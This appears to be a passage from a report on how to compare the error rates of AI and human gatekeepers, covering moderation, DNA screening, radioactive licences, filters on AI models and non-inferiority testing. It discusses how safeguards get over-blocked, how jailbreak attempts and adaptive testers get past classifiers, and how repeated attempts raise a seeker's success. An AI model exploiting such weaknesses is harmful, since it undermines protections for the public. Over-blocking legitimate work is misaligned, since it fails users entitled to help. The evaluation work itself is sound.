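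Drecksler (2026) reports that TikTok had 3,738 human moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, down 41% from 6,354 in October 2024. Automated systems made 94.1% of TikTok's removals in that half-year. A high automated share may mean that the software has become very good, or that fewer people are left to find what it misses.

A platform that wants a human baseline should measure its moderators' error rate before software takes over the easy posts. After that, the remaining moderators see mainly difficult posts, and their error rate will probably rise even if they are as skilled as before. An AI system compared with them then would be held to a lower standard than if it were compared with the original workforce.

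### When trained reviewers disagree

The definition of a leak works only if someone can tell whether a post broke the rules. This is easy for many posts, but trained reviewers often disagree about insults, jokes, nudity in art and quotations from extremists. To estimate its precision, Meta has people label a sample of its decisions. Because these people sometimes make mistakes, Meta may have two of them review a post and ask a third to break a tie.

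Measured violation rates can change because reviewers label posts differently, even if the posts stay the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows that the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram (the estimated share of views that went to violating posts) rose by roughly half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how people labelled the samples. Anyone who took the earlier figure as a fixed baseline would have concluded that moderation was getting much worse.

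An evaluator with several reviewers must also decide how many have to object before a post counts as a violation. Suppose three trained reviewers look at 1,000 posts. They all agree that 40 break the rules and that 880 do not. For each of the other 80, each reviewer independently has a 50% chance of calling it a violation. A fourth moderator, equally well trained, removes the 40 clear violations and half of the other 80 posts.

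| A post counts as violating if | Violating posts | Leaks | Leak rate | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer objects | 110 | 35 | 32% | 5 |
| At least two object | 80 | 20 | 25% | 20 |
| All three object | 50 | 5 | 10% | 35 |

The moderator makes the same decisions in every row and never misses a clear violation, but the leak rate is 10%, 25% or 32% depending on the rule for settling disagreements. False refusals rise as the number of leaks falls. A published human leak rate is therefore incomplete without the rule, and an AI system's rate has to be calculated with the same rule to be comparable.

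As with the two kinds of bad loan, a combined leak rate could hide a serious failure. Under the majority rule, 40 of the 80 violating posts are clear and 40 are disputed. An AI system that left up 10 of each would match the moderator's 25% leak rate, even though the moderator removed every clear violation. The evaluator should report the two groups separately and set a much lower limit for clear violations. For disputed posts, a better test is whether the AI disagrees with trained reviewers more often than they disagree with each other. If it always disagrees in the same direction, such as by leaving up insults against one group, the platform should treat that as an error even if the overall disagreement rate looks normal.

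When the experts made their recommendations in 2019, Facebook was cautious about publishing such figures, saying that unclear cases would complicate measures of accuracy. Davy notes that the company already used such measures internally. Ambiguity is a better reason to publish the level of disagreement alongside the error rates than to publish neither, particularly for posts on which every reviewer agrees.

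Meta has said that it is starting to use AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content, so some of the labels may soon come from machines. This could make the labels more consistent and allow much larger samples. But if the AI that labels the posts misclassifies the same slang or symbols as the AI that moderates them, both will miss the same violations, and the measured prevalence will be too low. To find out how often that happens, Meta would need people to label some of the sample without seeing the AI's labels.

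## Dual-use information and materials

Social media companies could measure how often their moderators make mistakes, though few publish the results. Much dangerous knowledge, however, has no human gatekeeper whose error rate could be measured.

Dual-use information is hard to guard because legitimate and harmful work can involve the same steps. Scientists who make a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, also mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the same problem in computer security, where the skills a security team uses to find and fix a flaw can also help an attacker exploit it.

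Librarians lend microbiology textbooks without asking what readers plan to do with them, and anyone can search the web without giving a reason. No rule tells librarians to refuse, so they can't leak in the sense used here. But people guard some of the things a reader might need next, such as hazardous materials, the licences to buy them and unpublished results.

### DNA suppliers

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. A careful supplier checks both the sequence and the customer before shipping. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped parts of a dangerous virus in a 2023 test that his team ran with FBI approval.

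That is a rate of 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 99%. Like the shell-company figures, it depends on whose rules define an error. Screening was voluntary, so a supplier that checked nothing may not have broken its own rules. The sample also covers only one kind of request.

Later tests point the same way, but the researchers have not published the numbers. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay for a US think tank, acknowledges a heated debate over the methods of a 2025 study that found inadequate screening. It says that three unpublished studies support the general conclusion. Its writers helped with one of those studies and work at Sentinel Bio, which funds projects in this field, so they are not neutral.

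Sentinel Bio also supported a stress test by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), planned for 2024 and 2025. According to EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, the test would vary the customers and the riskiness of the sequences, which could show whether suppliers are stricter when the danger is greater. EBRC (2025) has since asked the US government to support stress tests by trusted third parties.

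The secrecy makes sense because an attacker could use a published list of leak rates by supplier to choose where to order. A regulator who wants a human baseline for DNA orders may therefore have to obtain it in confidence, and the public will have to trust the regulator's summary.

It is also unclear how many suppliers screen orders at all. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. According to IFP, a 2024 US framework let suppliers vouch for their own screening, and later tests found that some of them screened badly.

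IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would stop a dangerous order and 28% would not. According to the essay, deterrence and record-keeping should address much of the remaining risk, since an attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen risks an investigation with every order.

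Customer screening by DNA suppliers allows one direct comparison between AI and people. Reviewers look up a customer's publications and employer and check sanctions lists, which takes a person a long time. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. Since a gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, the human check could add as much as 20% to the cost of a first order, and the AI-assisted one less than 2%. A supplier would still need to know the leak rate before switching.

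### Licences for radioactive materials

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programmes for Congress, has covertly tested the controls on radioactive materials that could be used in a dirty bomb. In tests published in 2016, its investigators applied for licences in the names of invented companies. Officials stopped them in two of three cases. In the third, the investigators got a licence, and two suppliers were then ready to deliver amounts that together fell into a more dangerous category. The investigators did not complete the purchases.

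In 2022 GAO tested the sellers instead. Its investigators placed three orders without a genuine licence, and two succeeded, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, which regulates these materials. The third failed because someone recognised the licence as fraudulent.

Three attempts are too few to give a usable rate. For one leak in three attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 91%, and for two in three it is about 9% to 99%. The two results also can't be pooled, because one comes from a test of officials who issue licences and the other from a test of companies that rely on those licences.

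The tests are more useful for showing what caused the leaks. NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* says that the reviewer who issued the licence had not followed all the state's procedures. Software that completed every step might have prevented that leak. The 2022 leaks resulted more from missing information, and GAO recommended that sellers confirm each licence with the authority responsible for it. An AI system with the same paperwork as a human seller would also have needed that confirmation.

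GAO and the NRC also disagreed about how urgent the problem was. HSToday reports that NRC officials thought a dirty bomb made with this category of material would do too little damage to justify immediate orders, while an earlier GAO study had estimated hundreds of deaths. The NRC chose to draft a new rule, which was slower. Both knew about the same two leaks, so a more precise leak rate would not have settled their disagreement.

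### The bird flu papers

Journals and their advisers can hold back a result before it becomes public. Their hardest case came in 2011, when two research teams submitted papers describing how they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands submitted to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in the United States submitted to *Nature*. The work could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in the wild, but it might also help someone make one.

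In December 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers announced a pause in this kind of research the next month. In February 2012, a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board looked at revised versions of both papers in March 2012. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

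Nobody can calculate a leak rate from this episode, because the experts never agreed on the right answer. A third of the board still objected to Fouchier's paper after months of study, and the majority had changed its advice between December and March, partly because of new information and clearer manuscripts. Trained moderators also disagree about insults, but a platform can take a post down the next day, whereas a journal can't withdraw a method that people have already read.

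Officials had also looked for a way to give vetted scientists and health agencies the full details and everyone else a shortened version, but they could not set up a workable system in time. The journals therefore had to either publish the full details to everyone or withhold them from everyone, including the people watching for outbreaks.

### How AI developers treat borderline requests

AI companies now make decisions of this kind constantly, without an advisory panel for each one. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

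The principles Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 come close to a rule for setting refusal thresholds. Claude is meant to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message. It should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, because the danger is so great, and it can grant others even if most senders have bad motives, because little harm could follow. It must not give serious help with weapons capable of mass casualties, whatever the reason given. The principles therefore tie the threshold to the size of the possible harm, and they don't mention how often a human expert would have granted the request.

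A developer can also have its model answer part of a request. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it had trained the model to give the most helpful answer its safety rules allowed, rather than simply comply or refuse. A person with a dual-use question might get a general explanation without detailed, actionable steps. OpenAI reported that this made the model both safer and more helpful on dual-use questions than an earlier model trained to refuse.

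Anthropic's Fable models use a different kind of partial answer. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests and responses. If they detect a restricted topic, a less capable Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The weaker model's answer may be almost as good for someone asking about a blood test, but for a professional biologist who needs the strongest model, a fallback is much closer to a refusal. Anyone calculating a false refusal rate has to decide whether to count fallbacks.

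Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, including, as a safety margin, requests that were very likely harmless. The company reasoned that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

More capable models can need a wider margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the company widened the margin for computer security because the new model was better at it. The classifiers still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. The old threshold did not automatically suit the new model, even though the requests and the people sending them were much the same.

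### Published error rates for filters

In 2025, Mrinank Sharma and co-authors at Anthropic published estimates of both error rates for an earlier filter. They tested it with 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past the model's safeguards. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the filter and 4.4% of the time with it. On a sample of ordinary traffic, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

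Even such a small increase can produce more wrongful refusals than prevented leaks. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are bad, and that the test results apply to them. Per million requests, the filter would stop about 82 more bad ones than the unprotected model would, and would wrongly refuse about 3,800 more legitimate ones, or roughly 47 for each leak it prevented.

The main figures for the Fable models in 2026 are harder to convert into error rates:

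| Month | Reported result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| June | Fallbacks in less than 5% of sessions | Correct and mistaken blocks together |
| July | One known bypass stopped in over 99% of cases | Leaks for a single technique |
| August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Change in blocks |
| November | About 55% fewer blocks than the previous version | Change in blocks |

Anthropic's June figure depends heavily on the denominator. Fewer than one session in 20 involved a fallback, but almost every biology question did. A limit on the average false refusal rate would not have protected a biology teacher, who would have met the filter constantly even though a programmer might never have noticed it.

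*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports the July result, a leak rate of less than 1%. That rate covers only a technique that Anthropic already knew about and had designed the new filter to stop. Anthropic had also reported that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests in an outside partner's computer security test, but that result means little without the number of requests.

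A classifier could block fewer requests because it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it has become more lenient. Before the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, retrained it and checked that it still generally responded to harmful and dual-use research content. These steps make the first explanation plausible. A regulator would still want to compare the leak rate on the same requests before and after the update.

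Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that security blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% for Fable 5.2 in November. The overall reduction of 55% implies that about three-quarters of the earlier blocks concerned security, so it mainly reflects the change in security blocks. Anthropic describes the new safeguards as equally robust. If the August and November reductions can be combined, biology blocks were down to about 9% of their level at launch, which suggests that a large majority of the original biology blocks fell on requests Anthropic now considers safe to answer.

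### Access based on identity

A filter that sees only the wording of a request can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who asks the same question. Suppose 1,000 people send identical requests and 10 of them mean harm. Any threshold based on wording grants all the requests or refuses them all. If the company instead checks who is asking, and approves 800 of the 990 legitimate users and 1 of the 10 who mean harm, the leak rate is 10% and the false refusal rate is 19%. The extra information helps the gatekeeper tell legitimate users from harmful ones, as a prescription database does for a doctor.

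Anthropic applies this idea to its strongest models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the company released one underlying model in two forms in November 2026. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and computer security. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions.

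Pogorelec reports that Fable blocks most biology research tasks and penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Mythos users apply through a programme for security teams or one for life scientists, and the security programme has had three levels of access since October. In an earlier account of how it exempted users from some of its filters, Anthropic said its staff checked whether the user's organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept its information secure.

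A developer can also let people use a model for a specific task without approving them for everything. For example, business customers outside the security programme can use the stronger model, Mythos 5.2, for defensive work through a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks the repairs.

An AI company can manage this kind of access more easily than the journals could in 2012. Scientists who received the full bird flu methods could have passed them on, and no journal could have taken them back. Anthropic can close an account, though it can't take back answers the user has already received. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, use of the model also requires 30-day data retention by default for safety monitoring.

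Checking identity moves part of the leak problem to the people or software doing the checking. Those checks can fail, as they did when GAO's invented company got its licence, and an approved organisation can also employ someone dangerous. A developer should therefore covertly test its verification programme as well as its filters, and count how many legitimate applicants the programme turns away. A student or a small clinic may find the checks harder to pass than a large company with a compliance department.

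IFP describes proposals for a shared credential that a researcher could earn once and use with both DNA suppliers and AI platforms. This would save honest researchers time and could reveal suspicious patterns across suppliers. It would also make each mistaken approval more serious, because one wrongly issued credential could work with many suppliers and platforms.

### What a human baseline could mean here

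A rule that let an AI model give any answer a reader could find in a library would work reasonably well for facts. Refusing to explain how vaccines work, for example, protects nobody, because the explanation is in school textbooks.

The comparison with human gatekeepers works much less well for tailored help. A librarian can point to a shelf of books but won't spend three weeks working out why a particular experiment keeps failing. An AI model can look at a user's results, suggest the likely mistake and revise the plan the next day. The closest human equivalent is an experienced colleague or a paid consultant.

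Investigators could in principle measure how often such experts agree to help suspicious strangers. A realistic test would be risky, because each expert who agreed would give someone hazardous advice. The result would also miss much of what protected the public before AI models, because experts were scarce and busy, and most people with bad intentions probably never found one to ask. An AI model is available to anyone at any hour, so it could refuse at the same rate as those experts and still help far more such people.

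The DNA suppliers' leak rate is also a poor baseline for AI advice. A person who wants to misuse biology may need both materials and skilled help, so each gatekeeper can stop some of the people the other lets through. Suppose 100 such people need both, suppliers serve 95% of them and an AI model helps 20%. If the two decisions are independent, 19 people get both. Halving the AI's leak rate would prevent about 10 of those cases, while raising it to match the suppliers' 95% would let about 90 people get both. If suppliers served only 10%, just 2 people would get both at the AI's original 20% rate, and halving that rate would prevent 1 case. Stricter AI refusals therefore prevent more harm when suppliers screen poorly, so a high supplier leak rate is a reason to make the AI stricter.

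Another baseline is what people can achieve without the AI, regardless of how often anyone refuses them. This resembles Anthropic's definition of uplift, which is help towards serious harm that a person could not have got from other sources such as search engines, and it leads to a standard based on marginal risk. Researchers can measure this experimentally. In a trial that Sentinel Bio helped to fund, 153 people with no biology experience spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with access to mid-2025 AI models and some without. IFP reports that AI gave no substantial advantage on the full set of tasks needed to build a virus, though the group with access did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks.

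That result is already old. By September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. This baseline has to be measured again with each major model, and the result depends as much on the comparison group as on the model. Estimates of how much the newest system adds would differ depending on whether its users are compared with people who have a search engine, last year's AI or neither.

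A parity standard can still work for jobs that people already do, such as checking customers who order DNA or reviewing licence applications, if someone measures both error rates first. No human gatekeeper controlled access to weeks of on-demand expert help, so there is no human leak rate for an AI system to match.

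## Testing an AI gatekeeper on the same terms

Where people already make a decision, an evaluator can compare them with an AI system by giving both the same requests. If the human error rate comes from an old audit and the AI error rate from a new test, any gap may reflect different requests, rules or grading. The car-lending experiment avoided this problem by assigning applications at random, but it measured defaults rather than leaks. A fair test also needs requests with established right answers.

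### Choosing the requests

The evaluator starts with a random sample of recent real requests, including ones that human gatekeepers refused. The evaluator should keep incomplete forms and odd cases in the sample, because the AI will have to deal with them too.

Bad requests are usually rare, so the evaluator adds a known number of them to the test. A lender might add 400 applications with forged payslips and 400 from honest people with too much debt, to report a separate leak rate for each. Past cases that investigators uncovered are good templates for these test requests, which the AI's developer should not write. The sample of real requests will also contain some undetected bad ones, so experts still have to check it.

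People may notice if a test contains far more bad requests than usual. A reviewer who normally sees 5% bad requests and suddenly sees 50% will probably become more suspicious, approving fewer bad requests but refusing more legitimate ones. Software that scores each request separately won't react in this way. Keeping the share at 5% makes the test large, since 1,240 bad requests would require 24,800 requests in total. An organisation can slip the test requests into the normal queue over several months, as long as someone stops any that are approved before money or goods go out.

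The AI and the human gatekeepers should then work under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with people, recommends giving both the same instructions, response format and access to tools. For gatekeepers, this means the same files and written rules, and the same freedom to ask the applicant a question or escalate the case.

The AI may have information that human gatekeepers lack, such as every pharmacy's records. The evaluator can run the test twice, once with equal information and once with whatever each side would normally have. The test with normal information shows whether replacing people with the AI would reduce leaks, and the test with equal information shows how much of that improvement the organisation could get by giving its staff the same records.

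### What a human baseline needs

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities. Its section on human baselines draws on recommendations by Wei and co-authors (2025). Under the standard, a report should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, how much time they had and what tools they could use. The fullest reports would also describe how the evaluators motivated the participants, how long participants spent on a typical question and how their test differed from the AI's.

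Evaluators often leave these details out. *HumanVQA* (2026) describes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

The choice of people to compare an AI with depends on what the test is meant to measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, which suits a test of general ability. An AI underwriter should be compared with a random sample of the underwriters it would replace, because volunteers may be unusually careful and a manager may pick the best underwriters.

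The number of underwriters tested matters as well as the number of decisions. Suppose underwriters' leak rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If 5 underwriters each judge 248 bad requests, their 1,240 decisions give about as much information about underwriters in general as 230 independent decisions would. If 62 underwriters each judge 20 bad requests, their 1,240 decisions are equivalent to about 930 independent ones.

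McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving people enough time, suitable tools and strong incentives, because they want to measure experts at their best. For a parity standard, people should work under their usual conditions. If an underwriter normally spends six minutes on a file, a test that allows an hour and pays a bonus for accuracy will produce a baseline that the lender has never achieved. Rushed or poorly paid participants would produce a baseline that is too easy for the AI to match. A second test with more time per file would show whether the organisation could reduce leaks by giving its staff more time.

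### Grading without seeing who decided

A panel should decide which requests are bad before it sees any answers, using the same written rules for the AI and the human gatekeepers. If the panel also judges the answers, the evaluator should first remove anything that reveals who wrote them. An AI's long, fluent explanation is easy to recognise, so it may be best to show the panel only the decision and what the applicant would have received.

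Reviewers who see an AI's answer first tend to adopt it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label excerpts from recorded community conversations by topic. Some worked unaided, while others saw an AI model's suggested labels. The researchers then scored the model against the majority view of five people, using an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

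GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were the same both times. Agreement among reviewers also rose, with all five choosing 8% of the model's labels when unaided and 38% when the labels were already highlighted on the screen. High agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that its members judged independently. The topics were open to interpretation, and the effect may be smaller where the rules are clear.

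Using another AI system as the grader doesn't remove the problem. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that an earlier score also sways AI graders, and that neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect in the case tested. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of text labelling, people saw the model's output only after recording their own judgement. The model then helped them find some examples they had overlooked. A grading panel could do the same, but it should also recheck some cases where everyone agreed, since people and AI can make the same mistake.

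The final report should give both error rates for each side, with confidence intervals.

### Showing that the AI is not much worse

No test can prove that two leak rates are exactly equal. A common mistake is to run a small test, find no statistically significant difference and conclude that the AI is as good as people. Suppose people let through 10 of 100 bad requests and the AI lets through 16 of another 100. The difference is not significant, but the results are compatible with an AI leak rate almost 14 percentage points higher than the human one.

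A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the AI is not much worse than the human gatekeepers. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest excess leak rate they would tolerate. The AI passes only if the upper confidence limit for its excess leak rate is below that margin.

The number of bad requests that each side must judge is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [h(1 − h) + a(1 − a)] / (m − (a − h))²

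Here *h* and *a* are the expected human and AI leak rates, and *m* is the margin. The value z₁ depends on the acceptable risk of passing an AI that is worse than people by the full margin, and is 1.645 for a 5% risk (a one-sided 5% test). The value z₂ depends on the test's power, usually the chance that an AI exactly as good as people will pass, and is 0.842 for 80% power.

If both leak rates are 10% and the margin is 3 percentage points, the calculation is:

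n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.09 + 0.09) / 0.03² ≈ 1,240

The AI and the human gatekeepers can judge the same 1,240 requests. If they tend to wrongly let through the same ones, the evaluator needs fewer requests, because shared mistakes don't affect the difference between their error rates. For example, if half of each side's wrongly approved requests are shared, about 690 requests are enough.

A narrower margin makes the test much larger:

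| Margin | Bad requests per side, 5% risk | Bad requests per side, 2.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 112 | 142 |
| 5 points | 446 | 566 |
| 3 points | 1,237 | 1,570 |
| 1 point | 11,129 | 14,128 |

The 2.5% column matches the usual standard in European drug trials. All these figures assume that the AI is exactly as good as people. With the 3-point margin and 5% risk, the test needs about 405 bad requests if the AI's true leak rate is 8%, and about 2,900 if it is 11%.

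Suppose the test uses 1,240 requests per side and people leak 124, or 10%. If the AI leaks 130, its leak rate is 0.5 percentage points higher than the human rate, with an upper limit of about 2.5 points, so it passes. If a second AI leaks 143, the difference is 1.5 points, but the upper limit is about 3.6, so it fails. The second AI may still be good enough, but this result does not show that it is.

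Whoever sets the standard has to choose the margin by judging how much extra harm is acceptable. With a human leak rate of 10%, a 3-point margin could allow up to 300 extra leaks in every 10,000 bad requests. With a human rate of 2%, the same margin could allow the AI to leak two and a half times as often as people. Passing a non-inferiority test therefore shows that the AI is close to parity with people, to within the chosen margin.

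The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) strongly discourages changing the margin after seeing the results. It also advises against choosing a margin just because a trial of affordable size could meet it. Copying a typical margin from medicine would be unwise too. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 8 percentage points among trials that compared two proportions. With that margin, an AI could let through almost 18% of bad requests where people let through 10%.

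False refusals need their own margin. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* set a margin of 5 points for both kinds of error, missed cancers and false alarms, and judged them against outcomes over 39 months. Requiring an AI to pass both tests makes it harder for a good system to succeed. If each test has 80% power, an AI equal to people has about a 64% chance of passing both. Raising the power of each test to 90% increases that chance to 81%, but it also raises the number of bad requests needed in the main example from 1,240 to about 1,710.

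### An AI reviewer for government tenders

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a pilot system that assesses companies' bids for government contracts. Normally, two people score each bid independently, then settle any disagreement by discussion or by asking a third person. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of the two scorers.

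The researchers created 200 artificial bids and had both kinds of pair, two people and a person with the AI, assess them. The two people gave inconsistent assessments 3.0% of the time, and the person and the AI 2.8% of the time. The researchers had set a limit of 5% and concluded that the government could safely adopt the system.

The test compared how often the reviewers disagreed. No agreed correct scores existed, so the researchers could not tell whether the AI had approved bids that it should have rejected. Similarly consistent reviewers can have very different leak rates, a limitation that also applies to the agreement rates in the Utah pilot. Disagreement is also useful here because it leads to a second look. An AI that missed the same problems as its human partner would produce fewer disagreements and let more bad bids through.

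Lee, Zhu and colleagues compared the 2.8% rate itself with the 5% limit, so they did not use the limit as a non-inferiority margin either. Their formula, however, applies the limit to the difference between the two pairs, which was −0.2 points. A 5-point margin above the human rate of 3.0% would have allowed inconsistency of up to 8%.

Two hundred bids is also a small sample for such low rates. Six disagreements in 200 independent cases would give an upper confidence limit of nearly 6%, above the 5% threshold. The researchers reported 95% confidence that the rate was below 5%, but 2.8% of 200 is 5.6 bids, so they may have averaged several scores for each bid.

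The trial also left out two conditions of real use. Companies that want a contract may learn to write bids that appeal to the AI, and the trial couldn't detect this because its bids were artificial. The reviewers in the trial also worked independently, whereas the pilot system is meant to give the remaining human its assessments and reasons. That person may then disagree with it less often than the trial suggests.

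### How a test can mislead

Easy test requests make a weak gatekeeper look like a good one. Suppose people and the AI both catch every obvious bad request, but people let through 20% of the difficult ones and the AI lets through 40%. If half of real bad requests are difficult, people let through 10% overall and the AI 20%. If only a tenth of the bad requests in the test are difficult, those rates fall to 2% and 4%, and the gap appears to be 2 percentage points instead of 10.

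The test may be too easy if the human leak rate is well below the rate that covert tests or audits have found for the same job. The evaluator can also test a deliberately poor system, such as an outdated filter. If it scores about as well as the people, the test is too easy. Similarly, the European Medicines Agency recommends including a group of patients who receive a placebo, where that is ethical.

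A grader who looks only for a refusal can misscore partial answers. A chatbot may decline a request in its first sentence and then explain most of what the seeker wanted. Human gatekeepers also grant requests in part, as when a lender turns down a fraudulent application for $20,000 and offers $5,000 instead. If an AI fully grants 60 of 1,000 bad requests and partly grants another 40, its leak rate is 6% or 10%, depending on whether the evaluator counts partial answers. When the gap between the two figures is large, experts should judge whether each partial answer gave the seeker something useful.

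Even more leaks can go uncounted when an AI escalates requests to people. Suppose an AI receives 1,000 bad requests, grants 50, refuses 550 and escalates 400 to people who grant 20% of what they receive. Those people grant another 80 bad requests, which brings the total to 130.

| Treatment of escalations | Leaks | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as correct | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Leave them out | 50 of 600 | 8.3% |
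| Follow them to the final decision | 130 of 1,000 | 13% |

If an AI gatekeeper has a high escalation rate and a low leak rate, an evaluator should check what happened to the escalated cases. The breast-screening study tested the whole process, including the arbitration that follows when readers disagree. A test of an AI gatekeeper should also include what happens after escalation, and the evaluator should report how much human time the escalations took.

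A fixed list of requests can't show how well the AI handles seekers who adapt. Tricks that fool people, such as a sympathetic story, may fail against software, while an oddly worded request that would make a person suspicious may succeed. The test should therefore include skilled testers who have time to study both the AI and the human gatekeepers and change their approach. If the AI grants 5% of the testers' requests in the first week and 25% in the fourth, the first figure applies only to seekers who have not yet learned how it works. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report whether testers tried to get around the safeguards and how much effort they made.

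Model updates can make a good test out of date. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that a company using another firm's model may not control when that firm changes it. The evaluator should record the exact version, its safeguards and the refusal threshold, and keep some test requests secret for reuse after each update. The evaluator should also compare which requests leaked, not just the total. Two versions might each leak 100 of 1,000 requests but share only 40 of those leaks, which would mean that the update had fixed 60 weaknesses and introduced 60 others.

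Testers should also compare each new version with the original human baseline, not just with the previous version. If each update is allowed to leak up to 3 percentage points more than the last, four updates could raise the leak rate from 10% to 22% without any of them failing a test.

Finally, a human reviewer may be much less effective after seeing the AI's recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers invented the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the figures don't show how often a real system would mislead doctors.

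Deference on this scale would let through more bad requests than a common safety calculation predicts. Suppose an AI recommends granting 20% of bad requests and a person checks every recommendation. If the person catches 80% of the AI's mistakes, 4% of bad requests are granted; if the person catches only 20%, the figure is 16%. The evaluator can measure deference by planting wrong recommendations among the right ones and comparing the reviewers' error rate with that of similar people who decide the same cases unaided.

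In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of AI in legal work, Williams (2026) recommends measuring how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Williams also notes that people can't reliably tell what an AI left out by checking only its output. If an AI summary of a loan file omits a second mortgage, the reviewer will find the mistake only by going back to the file. Some of the planted errors should therefore be omissions, and reviewers should have no more time to find them than they would at work.

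## Repeated attempts, shared weaknesses and scale

An AI gatekeeper can match the human leak rate in a fair test and still protect the public less well than people do. The tests described so far count errors per request, but a seeker can ask again after a refusal, which may take only a few seconds with an AI system.

### From a rate per request to a rate per seeker

If a seeker makes several independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

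P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here *p* is the leak rate per attempt and *k* is the number of attempts. Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next.

Suppose doctors grant 2% of bad requests. A seeker who visits 10 doctors has about an 18% chance of success (1 − 0.98^10). Few seekers would visit 100 doctors, because every visit takes time and money. If an AI system also grants 2% of bad requests but attempts take almost no time or money, a seeker who makes 100 of them has an 87% chance of success.

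To find the leak rate that would hold this seeker to a chosen chance of success *s*, the formula can be rearranged:

p = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/k)

With *s* at 18% and *k* at 100, the AI's leak rate per attempt must be about 0.2%, a tenth of the doctors' rate. The table shows how leak rates and attempts combine.

| Leak rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
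| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

Using an average for *k* can mislead, because some seekers are much more persistent than others. Suppose 90 of 100 seekers give up after one attempt and the other 10 are prepared to make 100. At a 2% leak rate, about 10% of seekers eventually succeed, but putting the average of 10.9 attempts into the formula would give 20%.

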